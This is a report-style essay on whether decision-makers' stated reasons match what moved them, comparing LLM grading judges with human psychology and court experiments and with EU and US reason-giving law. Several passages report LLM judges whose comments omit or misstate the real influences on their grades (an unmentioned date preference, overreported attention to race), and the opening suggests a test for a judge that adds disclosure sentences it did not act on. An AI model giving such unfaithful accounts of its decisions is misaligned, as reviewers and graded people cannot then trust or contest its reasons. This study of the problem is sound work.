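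This comment gives the candidate something to appeal against. Someone who thinks lawyers must be able to name the section can object to the sentence beginning "I have treated it" without disputing anything else. The separate remark on part (b) also prevents the strict reading from taking away marks unrelated to it.

A language model could learn to add a sentence about other readings to every comment, whether or not it had considered them. The dean can check this by putting the stricter reading into the rubric and running the judge again. If the comment was accurate, the mark for part (a) should fall to almost nothing and the mark for part (b) should stay the same. If the mark for part (a) hardly changes, the judge was not applying the reading it described, and its account of the alternatives did not reflect how it graded.

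A comment needs to disclose a choice of reading only when the choice would change the result and informed people disagree about it. Nearly every word in a rubric is vague to some degree, and a comment that discussed them all would be useless. The best evidence that informed people disagree comes from experts who have marked the same work separately. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that researchers find the disputed parts of a rubric before choosing an LLM judge, then test the judge against each legitimate human reading instead of the average. On the Thai answer, the examiners' marks average 5.3, close to what all three models gave, but no examiner thought the answer deserved that mark.

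## Experiments with people as deciders and as readers of reasons

Examiner A said the mark of 1 was for the missing section, but nobody checked whether that was the real reason. The examiner may have marked low after reading a much better answer, or may have disliked the candidate's style. The label swaps that exposed problems with the LLM judges' reasons are hard to run on people. Psychologists and lawyers have found other ways to test the reasons people give, and people do as badly in some of these tests as the machines did in theirs.

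### People who misname what moved them

In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and any reason that cited a difference in quality was false. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

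*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports an experiment in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered unrelated questions. Students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the related words doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students almost never mentioned the words they had memorised, although nearly all of them could still recall them. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. These statements may well have been true, but they didn't explain why memorising the words had made the answer more common.

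When the researchers asked directly about the memorised words, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably had an effect. To test whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an effect by an estimate of the number who had been affected. Suppose 20 of 100 students with a cue say "Tide" and 12 of 100 without it do so. The cue then changed about 8 answers, and if 16 students say it influenced them, the ratio is 200%. The actual ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody noticed a real influence, and for others far more students reported an influence than had been influenced. The language models that often mentioned an author's race also overreported an influence, since race had barely changed their verdicts.

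Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a decision and report that, rather than recalling how they decided. An older experiment by Norman Maier fits this account. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and told people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped no one. All of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

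If this explanation is right, an outsider should be able to guess a person's stated reasons about as well as the person can report them. Studies of bystanders support this. People are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, but they deny that the others affected them. People who only hear a description of the experiment also predict no effect. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models and found that simple classifiers, given only the input, could match a model's reports about itself.

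Nisbett and Wilson still expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real influence is noticeable and is the sort of thing people believe to be influential. A professor who gives a B-minus because the essay ignores the main objection will probably report this correctly, since everyone knows that such omissions lower grades. If the student's name lowered the grade instead, the professor will probably still give the omission as the reason.

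Critics of the argument complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the studies from Nisbett's group used inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of those studies found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. Other psychologists think that people's descriptions of their thoughts while working on a problem can be valuable evidence, even if their answers to questions afterwards are not. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

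Another weakness of the stockings study is that position may have changed how the stockings seemed to shoppers. If a shopper examined them from left to right and the last pair felt slightly smoother, "it felt smoother" would be a true account of the last step in her decision, and she would have no way of knowing that the order had produced the feeling. Like the professor who reads more critically because of a name and finds real faults, she would be giving an incomplete account but not making it up. This criticism is fair, but it wouldn't help a student whose grade depended on such a hidden step.

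### Reasons for a choice nobody made

An experiment with swapped photographs avoids some of these objections. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, so they had to explain a choice they had not made.

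People noticed only 46 of 354 such swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when later claims of having noticed are included. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no overall difference.

People who missed the swap went on to give reasons. Some of these can only have been about the face they had rejected, as when someone praised dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others must have been about the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said that she had been smiling. Many reasons were too general to classify. Three raters who did not know which reports followed a swap found no difference between those reports and the others in emotion, detail or confidence, and the two groups of reports were about the same length.

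Someone reading a professor's comments can't tell from the confidence or detail of a reason whether it led to the decision. A person who chose the smiling woman for her smile might describe the choice in the same tone as someone who is making up a reason. This doesn't mean that people invent all their reasons. Johansson and colleagues mention the possibility that invention is normal and truthful reporting the exception, but they call this a "radical reading" of their results.

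According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews with the participants afterwards had ruled out the possibility that they noticed the trick and were too polite to mention it. This is only partly satisfying, since it relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Later experiments give better support. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas after people had chosen between them. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the switch was from cinnamon-apple jam to bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended the method to investments and pensions. It summarises the earlier work as showing that many people miss the manipulation even when researchers allow for attention, engagement and social pressure.

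Most of these choices matter little to the people making them, and a preference between two strangers' faces may be weak. A professor would surely notice if someone replaced an A with a fail, but she might well miss a B-minus changed to a B, and she could defend the B truthfully by pointing to the essay's merits.

### What moved the judges and what they wrote

Unlike shoppers and students, judges are used to defending their choices, because they write reasons as part of their job and expect other lawyers to examine them. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether the reasons US federal judges write match what influences their decisions.

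The researchers gave 32 judges an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes and sentenced him to 27 years. The only legal question on appeal was whether aiding and abetting required help "specifically directed" at the crime. Both sides agreed that the general had to go free if it did. The judges had just under an hour to read the briefs and other documents on a tablet, reach a verdict and write a paragraph of reasons.

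One of the two things the experiment varied was the precedent. Half the judges received one that favoured the prosecution, and half received one that favoured the defence. Spamann and Kloehn's *Online Appendix* prints both. In the precedent favouring the prosecution, an earlier appeal had expressly rejected the requirement of specific direction, although a dissenting judge thought the point had not mattered to the result. In the one favouring the defence, an earlier appeal had used the words "specifically directed" while explaining how aiding and abetting differs from another form of liability, and the prosecution argued that the defence was quoting it out of context. A lawyer could reasonably follow or distinguish either precedent.

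The other difference was the defendant. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who chaired a nationalist-sounding party and advised the government on Serb victims of Albanian persecution after he retired. Ante Horvat was a Croat who became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and his lawyers told the court that he deeply regretted the bloodshed. Both men had helped the armed group in the same way, and none of the differences between them bore on the legal question.

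The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

These reasons therefore have the same fault as the LLM judges' comments on the stories, although the people who gave them had far more training in giving reasons. But the evidence covers the human judges only as a group. Each saw one defendant, so nobody can show that the author of a particular opinion would have voted the other way for the other man. An LLM judge, by contrast, can read the same pair of stories twice. The two generals also differed in nationality, later career and remorse, so the experiment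 cannot show which of these mattered. And with only 32 judges split between two defendants, precedent could have had a moderate effect that the experiment did not detect.

Judges in a Chinese version of the experiment made the opposite omission. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the case to 48 judges, whose highest court forbids them to cite ordinary earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Each judge received one of three precedents, which were weakly against the defendant, weakly for him or strongly for him. Of the judges given the strong precedent, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those given the other two. The judges spent 13% of their time reading the precedent and 4% reading statutes, but only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

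American judges wrote about a precedent that had no detectable influence on them and left out the defendant, who did influence them. Chinese judges often left out a precedent that had influenced them. In each country, the written reasons follow what the legal system lets a judge cite. The Chinese result also shows that judges can leave out a legitimate reason, since most legal systems accept an earlier decision on the same point as a good reason. An LLM judge told to apply a rubric is in a similar position, and its comments will probably use the rubric's vocabulary regardless of what lowered the grade.

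Neither result is settled. When 299 judges in seven countries, including China and the United States, decided the same appeal, precedent had a barely detectable effect, probably smaller than that of the defendant's legally irrelevant attributes. In a separate experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and about 50 minutes to decide it. They varied the law, whether it was a rule or a standard, and how sympathetic the parties were. They found "at best weak evidence" that the law mattered or that a rule constrained judges more than a standard. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, perhaps because a car crash arouses weaker feelings than a war crimes appeal. The safest conclusion from the two American experiments is that a judge's citation of the law is weak evidence that the law decided the case.

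### The same appeal before a language model

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same two variations. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students in the same experiment had also shown this pattern, while the federal judges had shown the reverse. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal materials and ignores the people involved.

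In this case, a justification from GPT-4o that relied on the precedent would have named something that affected its decisions. The judges' discussions of precedent were much poorer guides to their own decisions. But GPT-4o's justifications can't be assumed to be this accurate in general. Although it ignored the defendant's remorse in the legal brief, it was also one of the LLM judges that preferred stories with a recent date, an irrelevant label that it never mentioned.

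The two authors later repeated the car accident experiment on a newer model, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). The judges had been asked which state's law governed the accident. Under a rule, a court may apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while under a standard it asks which state has the closest connection to the dispute. The GPT model reached the legally correct result every time under both the rule and the standard. The human judges did so only about half the time. They did slightly better under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

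A perfect score raises the question of how fuzzy the standard was in this test. If researchers can mark every answer right or wrong, the facts must have pointed clearly to one state, which made the case easy even though the same standard would be hard to apply elsewhere. The result shows that the model can apply loosely worded law to clear facts, but not how it would make a close call, such as choosing between a B and a B-minus.

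Following precedent more closely does not make GPT-4o the better judge. Students may stick to precedent because they have not yet learned when to depart from it, in which case the model's resemblance to them would count against it. Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judgment in the courts and not try to replicate all of it. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner similarly argued that language models are unlikely to replace human judges any time soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

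This defence of the judges would be a good one if they had softened a harsh rule that was not written with the defendant's circumstances in mind. But Horvat's later work for reconciliation had no bearing on whether he had aided a massacre years before. If the judges thought it should count, they could have written that down so that others could argue with it.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases where a legal rule conflicts with a fair result, which makes it more defensible to give the circumstances some weight. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against fairness. The models mostly ignored fairness when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in their reasoning, and disregarded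 the legal rules when told to be just. Prompting the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

Precedents had little effect on the models in these experiments, which seems to contradict Posner and Saran. The results probably differ because the rule in Katz and Zamir's cases was already clear, so the models would have followed it with or without a precedent, whereas the outcome of the war crimes appeal depended on what the rule was.

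Katz and Zamir also found that requiring reasons had little effect on the models' responses, though it did affect people's. This adds to Peters's argument that people come under pressure to live up to the reasons they give. If a person decides differently because she knows she must justify the result, asking for reasons does some good even when they don't fully explain her decision. A college that asks its LLM judge for a comment with every grade cannot count on the same benefit, because the grade would probably have been the same without the comment.

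### What reasons do to their readers

The dean in this report has so far read reasons unusually carefully. Experiments on real readers began with the expert systems that followed MYCIN. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated system that offered three kinds of explanation. A trace listed the steps the system had taken, as MYCIN's did. A justification gave the auditing knowledge that made a step reasonable, which is roughly what Clancey found missing from MYCIN. A strategy described the system's overall plan for the problem.

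Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications had the greatest effect. This preference is sensible, because a professional who already knows the field learns more from the reason for a rule than from its number. But Ye and Johnson measured changes in belief, and they were interested in auditing partly because nobody can readily verify whether such judgments are correct, so we can't tell from their study whether the auditors were right to be persuaded. With only 20 auditors, the ranking of the three kinds of explanation is also less secure than the general finding.

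A reason may persuade people even if it has no content. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. For five pages, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told "because I have to make copies". The last reason is "placebic", meaning that it has the form of an explanation but contains no information. For twenty pages, it worked no better than no reason (24% agreed in both cases), while the real reason raised agreement to 42%. So people were more willing to accept an empty reason when the request was small.

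In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with a computer program that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into three groups, which received real explanations, placebic ones or none. People trusted the program about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones. Ten people per group is far too few to prove that the two are equally effective, but the result is a warning about grading comments. A busy student might not notice that "This essay received a B-minus because its overall quality corresponds to that level" is placebic.

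Language models seldom give reasons so empty. Their reasons usually contain claims about the case, so a reader could in principle use them to catch mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this. In the experiment, 308 participants answered factual questions with the help of a model's responses, some of which were wrong. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong responses. They relied less on wrong responses when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

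An average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone checks a model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Whenever she rejects an answer, she gives the opposite one. Without explanations, she accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, so she gets 60 + 10 = 70 correct. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 4 of the wrong ones, so she gets 72 + 4 = 76 correct. The explanations have improved her score, but she now catches only 4 of the model's 20 mistakes, down from 10, so they have made her worse at her job if the college employs her to catch mistakes.

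Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence in its answer.

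All of this work on language models used questions with known answers, because researchers need an answer key to count the mistakes people miss. Fuzzy standards usually provide no answer key, so nobody can count how many undeserved B-minuses a dean has accepted because the comments were persuasive. The finding about sources and contradictions still applies, since both give the reader something to check. A comment that quotes the paragraph it criticises is easier to check than one that calls the argument "somewhat underdeveloped". A dean who wants readers to catch errors should therefore ask for comments with quotations, though readers still have to look at the paragraph.

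### When readers prefer the machine's moral reasons

Some of the most favourable evidence for machine justifications comes from moral questions. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults pairs of short passages explaining why some act was right or wrong. A person had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other, but participants were not told this at first. They rated GPT-4's passages as better on almost every dimension, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, participants identified it more often than chance, perhaps partly because of its high quality.

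*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice on the same dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This is a harder comparison than one with ordinary people, few of whom practise writing about ethics. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

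These studies show that a language model can write moral reasons that people find at least as convincing as a professional's. Machine reasons therefore need not sound alien to human concerns, contrary to what Weizenbaum's comparison with foreigners might suggest. But the ratings measure only plausibility, so a rating of "correct" records the reader's agreement. Participants saw a finished passage and had no evidence of what had produced it, so they could not judge whether it was faithful. They could judge soundness only as far as they could tell a good moral argument from an attractive one, and the studies did not independently check that ability.

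Expert readers have this problem too. The jury in the Polish exam also found the models' judgments convincing at first, but it could check the statutes they cited. A moral argument has some claims that readers can look up, but fewer. Researchers could take a justification that readers rate highly, change one fact so that it no longer fits the dilemma, and show the new version to other readers. If the ratings hardly fell, they would be measuring how well the justification was written. The same test would work on grading comments, by attaching a good comment to the wrong essay.

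### What the comparison with people supports

People's stated reasons may not be what moved them to decide. The federal judges' opinions left out the defendant, shoppers denied that position affected their choices, and Clancey found that many physicians could not justify rules they followed every day. Anyone who rejects an LLM judge's comment as a justification only because it may not reflect what moved the model therefore has to reject many human justifications too. As in the double-standard dispute, however, one can accept that and trust both kinds of justification less.

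The experiments do not support the stronger claim that machines are as faithful as people, or more so. A 13% detection rate for swapped photographs, a 45-point gap between two generals and a 16-point shift between two dates measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. To compare professors with an LLM judge, researchers would have to give both the same essays with the same names attached, dividing the essays among many professors so that none read the same essay twice. Even then, the result would hold only for those models and those names.

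A human failing does not make a machine's reasons sound, either. If the professor marked an essay down because of a name and the LLM judge marked it down because of a date, both grades are bad, and the professor's grade does not make the LLM judge's more acceptable. The dean would still have to read the essay to find out whether it really ignores the main objection.

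## Deployed systems and the legal duty to give reasons

Grant and colleagues argued that decision-makers have a moral duty to give people due consideration. Laws that require reasons have more practical aims. They are supposed to let a person understand a decision, contest it and have someone else review it. Suppose a grader gives an essay a B-minus and comments that it didn't answer the main objection. A student who thinks it did can take the comment to the dean, point to the page and ask for a new grade. The comment helps her do this even if it had nothing to do with how the grader reached the B-minus.

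### One refusal and two letters

Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan, and the bank writes to her, "Your monthly income of €1,200 is too low for repayments of €210." She earns €2,100, but somebody swapped the first two digits. She sends a payslip, and a reviewer corrects the figure and runs the program again. The letter was incomplete, because the program had also deducted points for her three changes of address in two years. But it contained a specific claim about her that she could check against a document.

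Suppose a bank has an applicant's income wrong and refuses her a loan, writing, "You did not meet our lending criteria." This is true of everyone the bank refuses. She doesn't find out about the error, so she has no reason to send a payslip, and a reviewer who gets her complaint doesn't know where to start.

The omission in the first letter could still hurt her. If the program refuses her again because of the address changes, she will have lost a few weeks, though she can then ask about those changes too. The harm is worse if the missing factor is one the bank may not lawfully use, such as her ethnicity, because correcting her income would never reveal it.

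Reasons matter more to a refused loan applicant than the bank's results do. The bank can count how many of its borrowers default, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore has little record of whether its refusals were correct, even though the standard, repayment, looks clear.

### Billions of statements of reasons

The European Union has the largest collection of reasons for decisions of this kind. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform that restricts someone's post, listing or account to send that person a statement of reasons. The platform must give the facts it relied on, disclose any use of automated means, and identify the law or the part of its terms that the content broke. It must also explain why that ground applies. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that this presupposes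 that someone can trace each decision to a particular clause. The statement should be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively.

Platforms also file these statements in a public database. According to *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), the upload is automatic, and Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) call the arrangement "automated transparency". At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed about 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day, submitted by 367 active platforms. Platforms made 43% of the decisions fully automatically.

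These totals provide little information about hateful posts. Kieran Maynard, who analysed the database on his blog, found that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost entirely for product listings that the marketplace does not accept. It is usually much clearer whether a listing belongs in a shop than whether a joke is hateful. The 43% therefore mostly reflects shopping listings, and a researcher interested in fuzzy standards would first have to select the relevant platforms and categories.

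The stated grounds are often vague. The most frequently reported violation in the Commission's summary is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", a catch-all that a platform can choose without specifying which rule the user broke. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* cites Kaushal and colleagues as finding that over 99.8% of statements used this category, but the figure may cover contractual grounds of any kind. The explanation offered for it is that platforms find their own terms easier to invoke than laws that vary between countries. That would explain why they rely on their terms, but not why they choose the catch-all. Either way, platforms very rarely tell users that their content was illegal.

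The wording is uniform too. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* summarises earlier research which found that most of what platforms submit cites only a breach of the terms. Uniform wording can be reasonable, as when a shop rejects a million listings with the same sentence because it doesn't sell used tyres. But if a user quotes a racist remark in order to condemn it, and the platform removes the post with the sentence "This post violates our hate speech policy", she can only guess what the platform objected to. If the platform had written "The post describes immigrants as vermin", she could reply that those were a politician's words and that her next sentence attacked them.

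Anyone can use these records to check whether a platform gives reasons and how specific they are. Appeal records also show how often challenges succeed. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in one period, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

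People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so the success rate of appeals can be much higher than the error rate of all moderation decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. If 50 users appeal and 26 win, the success rate is 52%, but the error rate is 5%. The 52% does show that review changes many of the decisions that users appeal. It would be more informative to know whether users given specific reasons appealed or won more often than users given a stock phrase.

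The database cannot show whether the stated reason caused the decision. For example, a program might remove a post because forty people reported it, and the platform might then cite its hate speech clause. The statement would be the same if the program had removed the post for its wording. Telling the two cases apart would require running the program on the same post without the reports, as in the label-swap experiments, which users cannot do.

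### What a credit agency has to explain

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has gone further for automated credit checks. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so knowing it can only have made the refusal more puzzling. She complained to the data protection authority.

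The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had neither provided this nor adequately explained why it couldn't. But the court that had to enforce the decision did not know what the company should hand over, so it asked the CJEU.

The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because a formula is neither concise nor intelligible to most people. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

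The word "actually" means that the description must be faithful, not just plausible. The suggestion about different data also gives reviewers a claim to test. If the bank in the invented example writes "We would have approved the loan with an income of €1,500", anyone with access to the program can enter €1,500 and check whether it approves the loan. A company could still be selective by truthfully mentioning the income but leaving out that a different postcode would also have changed the result.

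Companies often say that they can't explain a score without giving away trade secrets. The Court held that a company that says this must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A country may not have a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the ruling makes a provision of Austria's data protection act unlawful. Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to draw attention to it.

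Under this procedure, the customer may receive a short explanation, while an official checks it against the program. This will work only if the official has the time and skill. The CJEU left the customer's own case for the Austrian court to decide.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rule covers decisions made by automated means, so it may not help when a lecturer reads an LLM judge's comment and then signs the grade. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses such mixed decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision has legal effects or affects someone in a similarly significant way. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the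 decision. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

Annex III covers some uses of AI in education, employment and credit, among other fields. A student denied a degree because of an LLM judge's grades might therefore have a claim, though a student with a single B-minus probably would not. The college would have to explain the roles of the LLM judge and the lecturers, so forwarding the comments alone would not be enough. But Article 86 does not contain the CJEU's phrase about principles "actually applied", and a court would have to decide whether a plausible but unfaithful explanation can be "meaningful".

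It is not straightforward to say when people can start using this right. A few days before the Act was due to become generally applicable on 2 August 2026, the EU published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act as a whole still became applicable on that date, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* against assuming that every deadline has moved.

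Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The applicant's reading seems slightly better, because the legislators could have postponed Article 86 by name and apparently did not, but it is not safe to rely on until a court has ruled.

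### Principal reasons in US credit law

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for turning applicants down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Writing that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score is not enough, so the second letter in the invented example would be unlawful.

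The official commentary on Regulation B suggests ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to find the principal reasons for denying an applicant. One is to compare her points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose she got 5 points for the length of her credit history, where that group averaged 22, and 20 points for income, where it averaged 30. The gaps are 17 and 10, so the lender should list the length of her credit history first and her income second. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

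The same commentary requires a lender to disclose the reason it actually acted on, even if the applicant cannot see what that reason has to do with repaying a loan. Its example is the age of the applicant's car. American lenders need not give a complete account, but they may not replace a principal reason with a more respectable one. The DSA puts more weight on the connection between the facts and a rule, so a platform could satisfy a reader of its statement by citing a clause that covers the post, even if something else triggered the removal.

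The subtraction is simple when a score adds up separate points. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on age, address and many other inputs, and different methods of dividing up the result can produce different "principal" reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, took the position that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from doing so. In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the true one.

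The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The National Law Review's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push* (2025) reports that one of the Bureau's stated aims was to reduce unwarranted compliance burdens. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. It did remove the regulator's published view that this duty can rule out a model altogether. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, where a judge may find the reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

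### Reasons from ChatGPT in a federal court

In May 2026, a US court ruled on a government decision for which a language model had written more than a thousand one-sentence reasons. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded grants to scholars, museums and other organisations. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes how the government chose which grants to cancel.

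President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated their grants for any connection with DEI. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then looked for more grants to cancel. Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

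"DEI" is a vague term, and the words "at all" in Fox's question set the threshold about as low as possible. When a whaling museum wanted to build an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton, ChatGPT answered that an inclusive experience was "aligned with DEI principles". It also said that digitising old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra related to DEI, because this would share "valuable cultural heritage". Other answers were less strange. A film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust does concern people who have been persecuted and overlooked, so yes was a defensible answer to Fox's question, and the objection to cancelling that grant is to the standard itself.

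Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know where they came from. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. When lawyers later showed him some of the rationales, he agreed that one mischaracterised the grant.

DOGE drafted nearly identical letters and sent them to the scholars under McDonald's name. The letters included none of these sentences, and the version that McMahon reprints does not mention DEI. It states that the recipient's grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, though nobody had checked whether each recipient had broken them. A historian who read this letter could not have guessed that a remark about marginalised voices had counted against her, so she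 could not have contested it.

The court learned how the government had selected the grants only because it insisted on seeing the documents. The government first produced 27, none of which showed how anyone had made the selection. After Judge McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it handed over about 3,700 more, including material on the use of ChatGPT. McMahon wrote that without them the court could not have determined whether the government's stated justifications reflected how it had actually decided. The DSA database lacks this information.

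The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this defence and treated the reasons as the government's own. Moor likewise thought that "the computer says so" should carry no weight as a defence. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with a rationale and spared the grant. On the commitment view, McMahon was right, because the people who used ChatGPT's sentences have to answer for them.

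McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The law firm LCW reports that she ordered the government to rescind the letters and permanently barred it from enforcing the cancellations. The order did not require immediate payment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, but the Free Speech Center at MTSU says the agency has begun restoring the grants.

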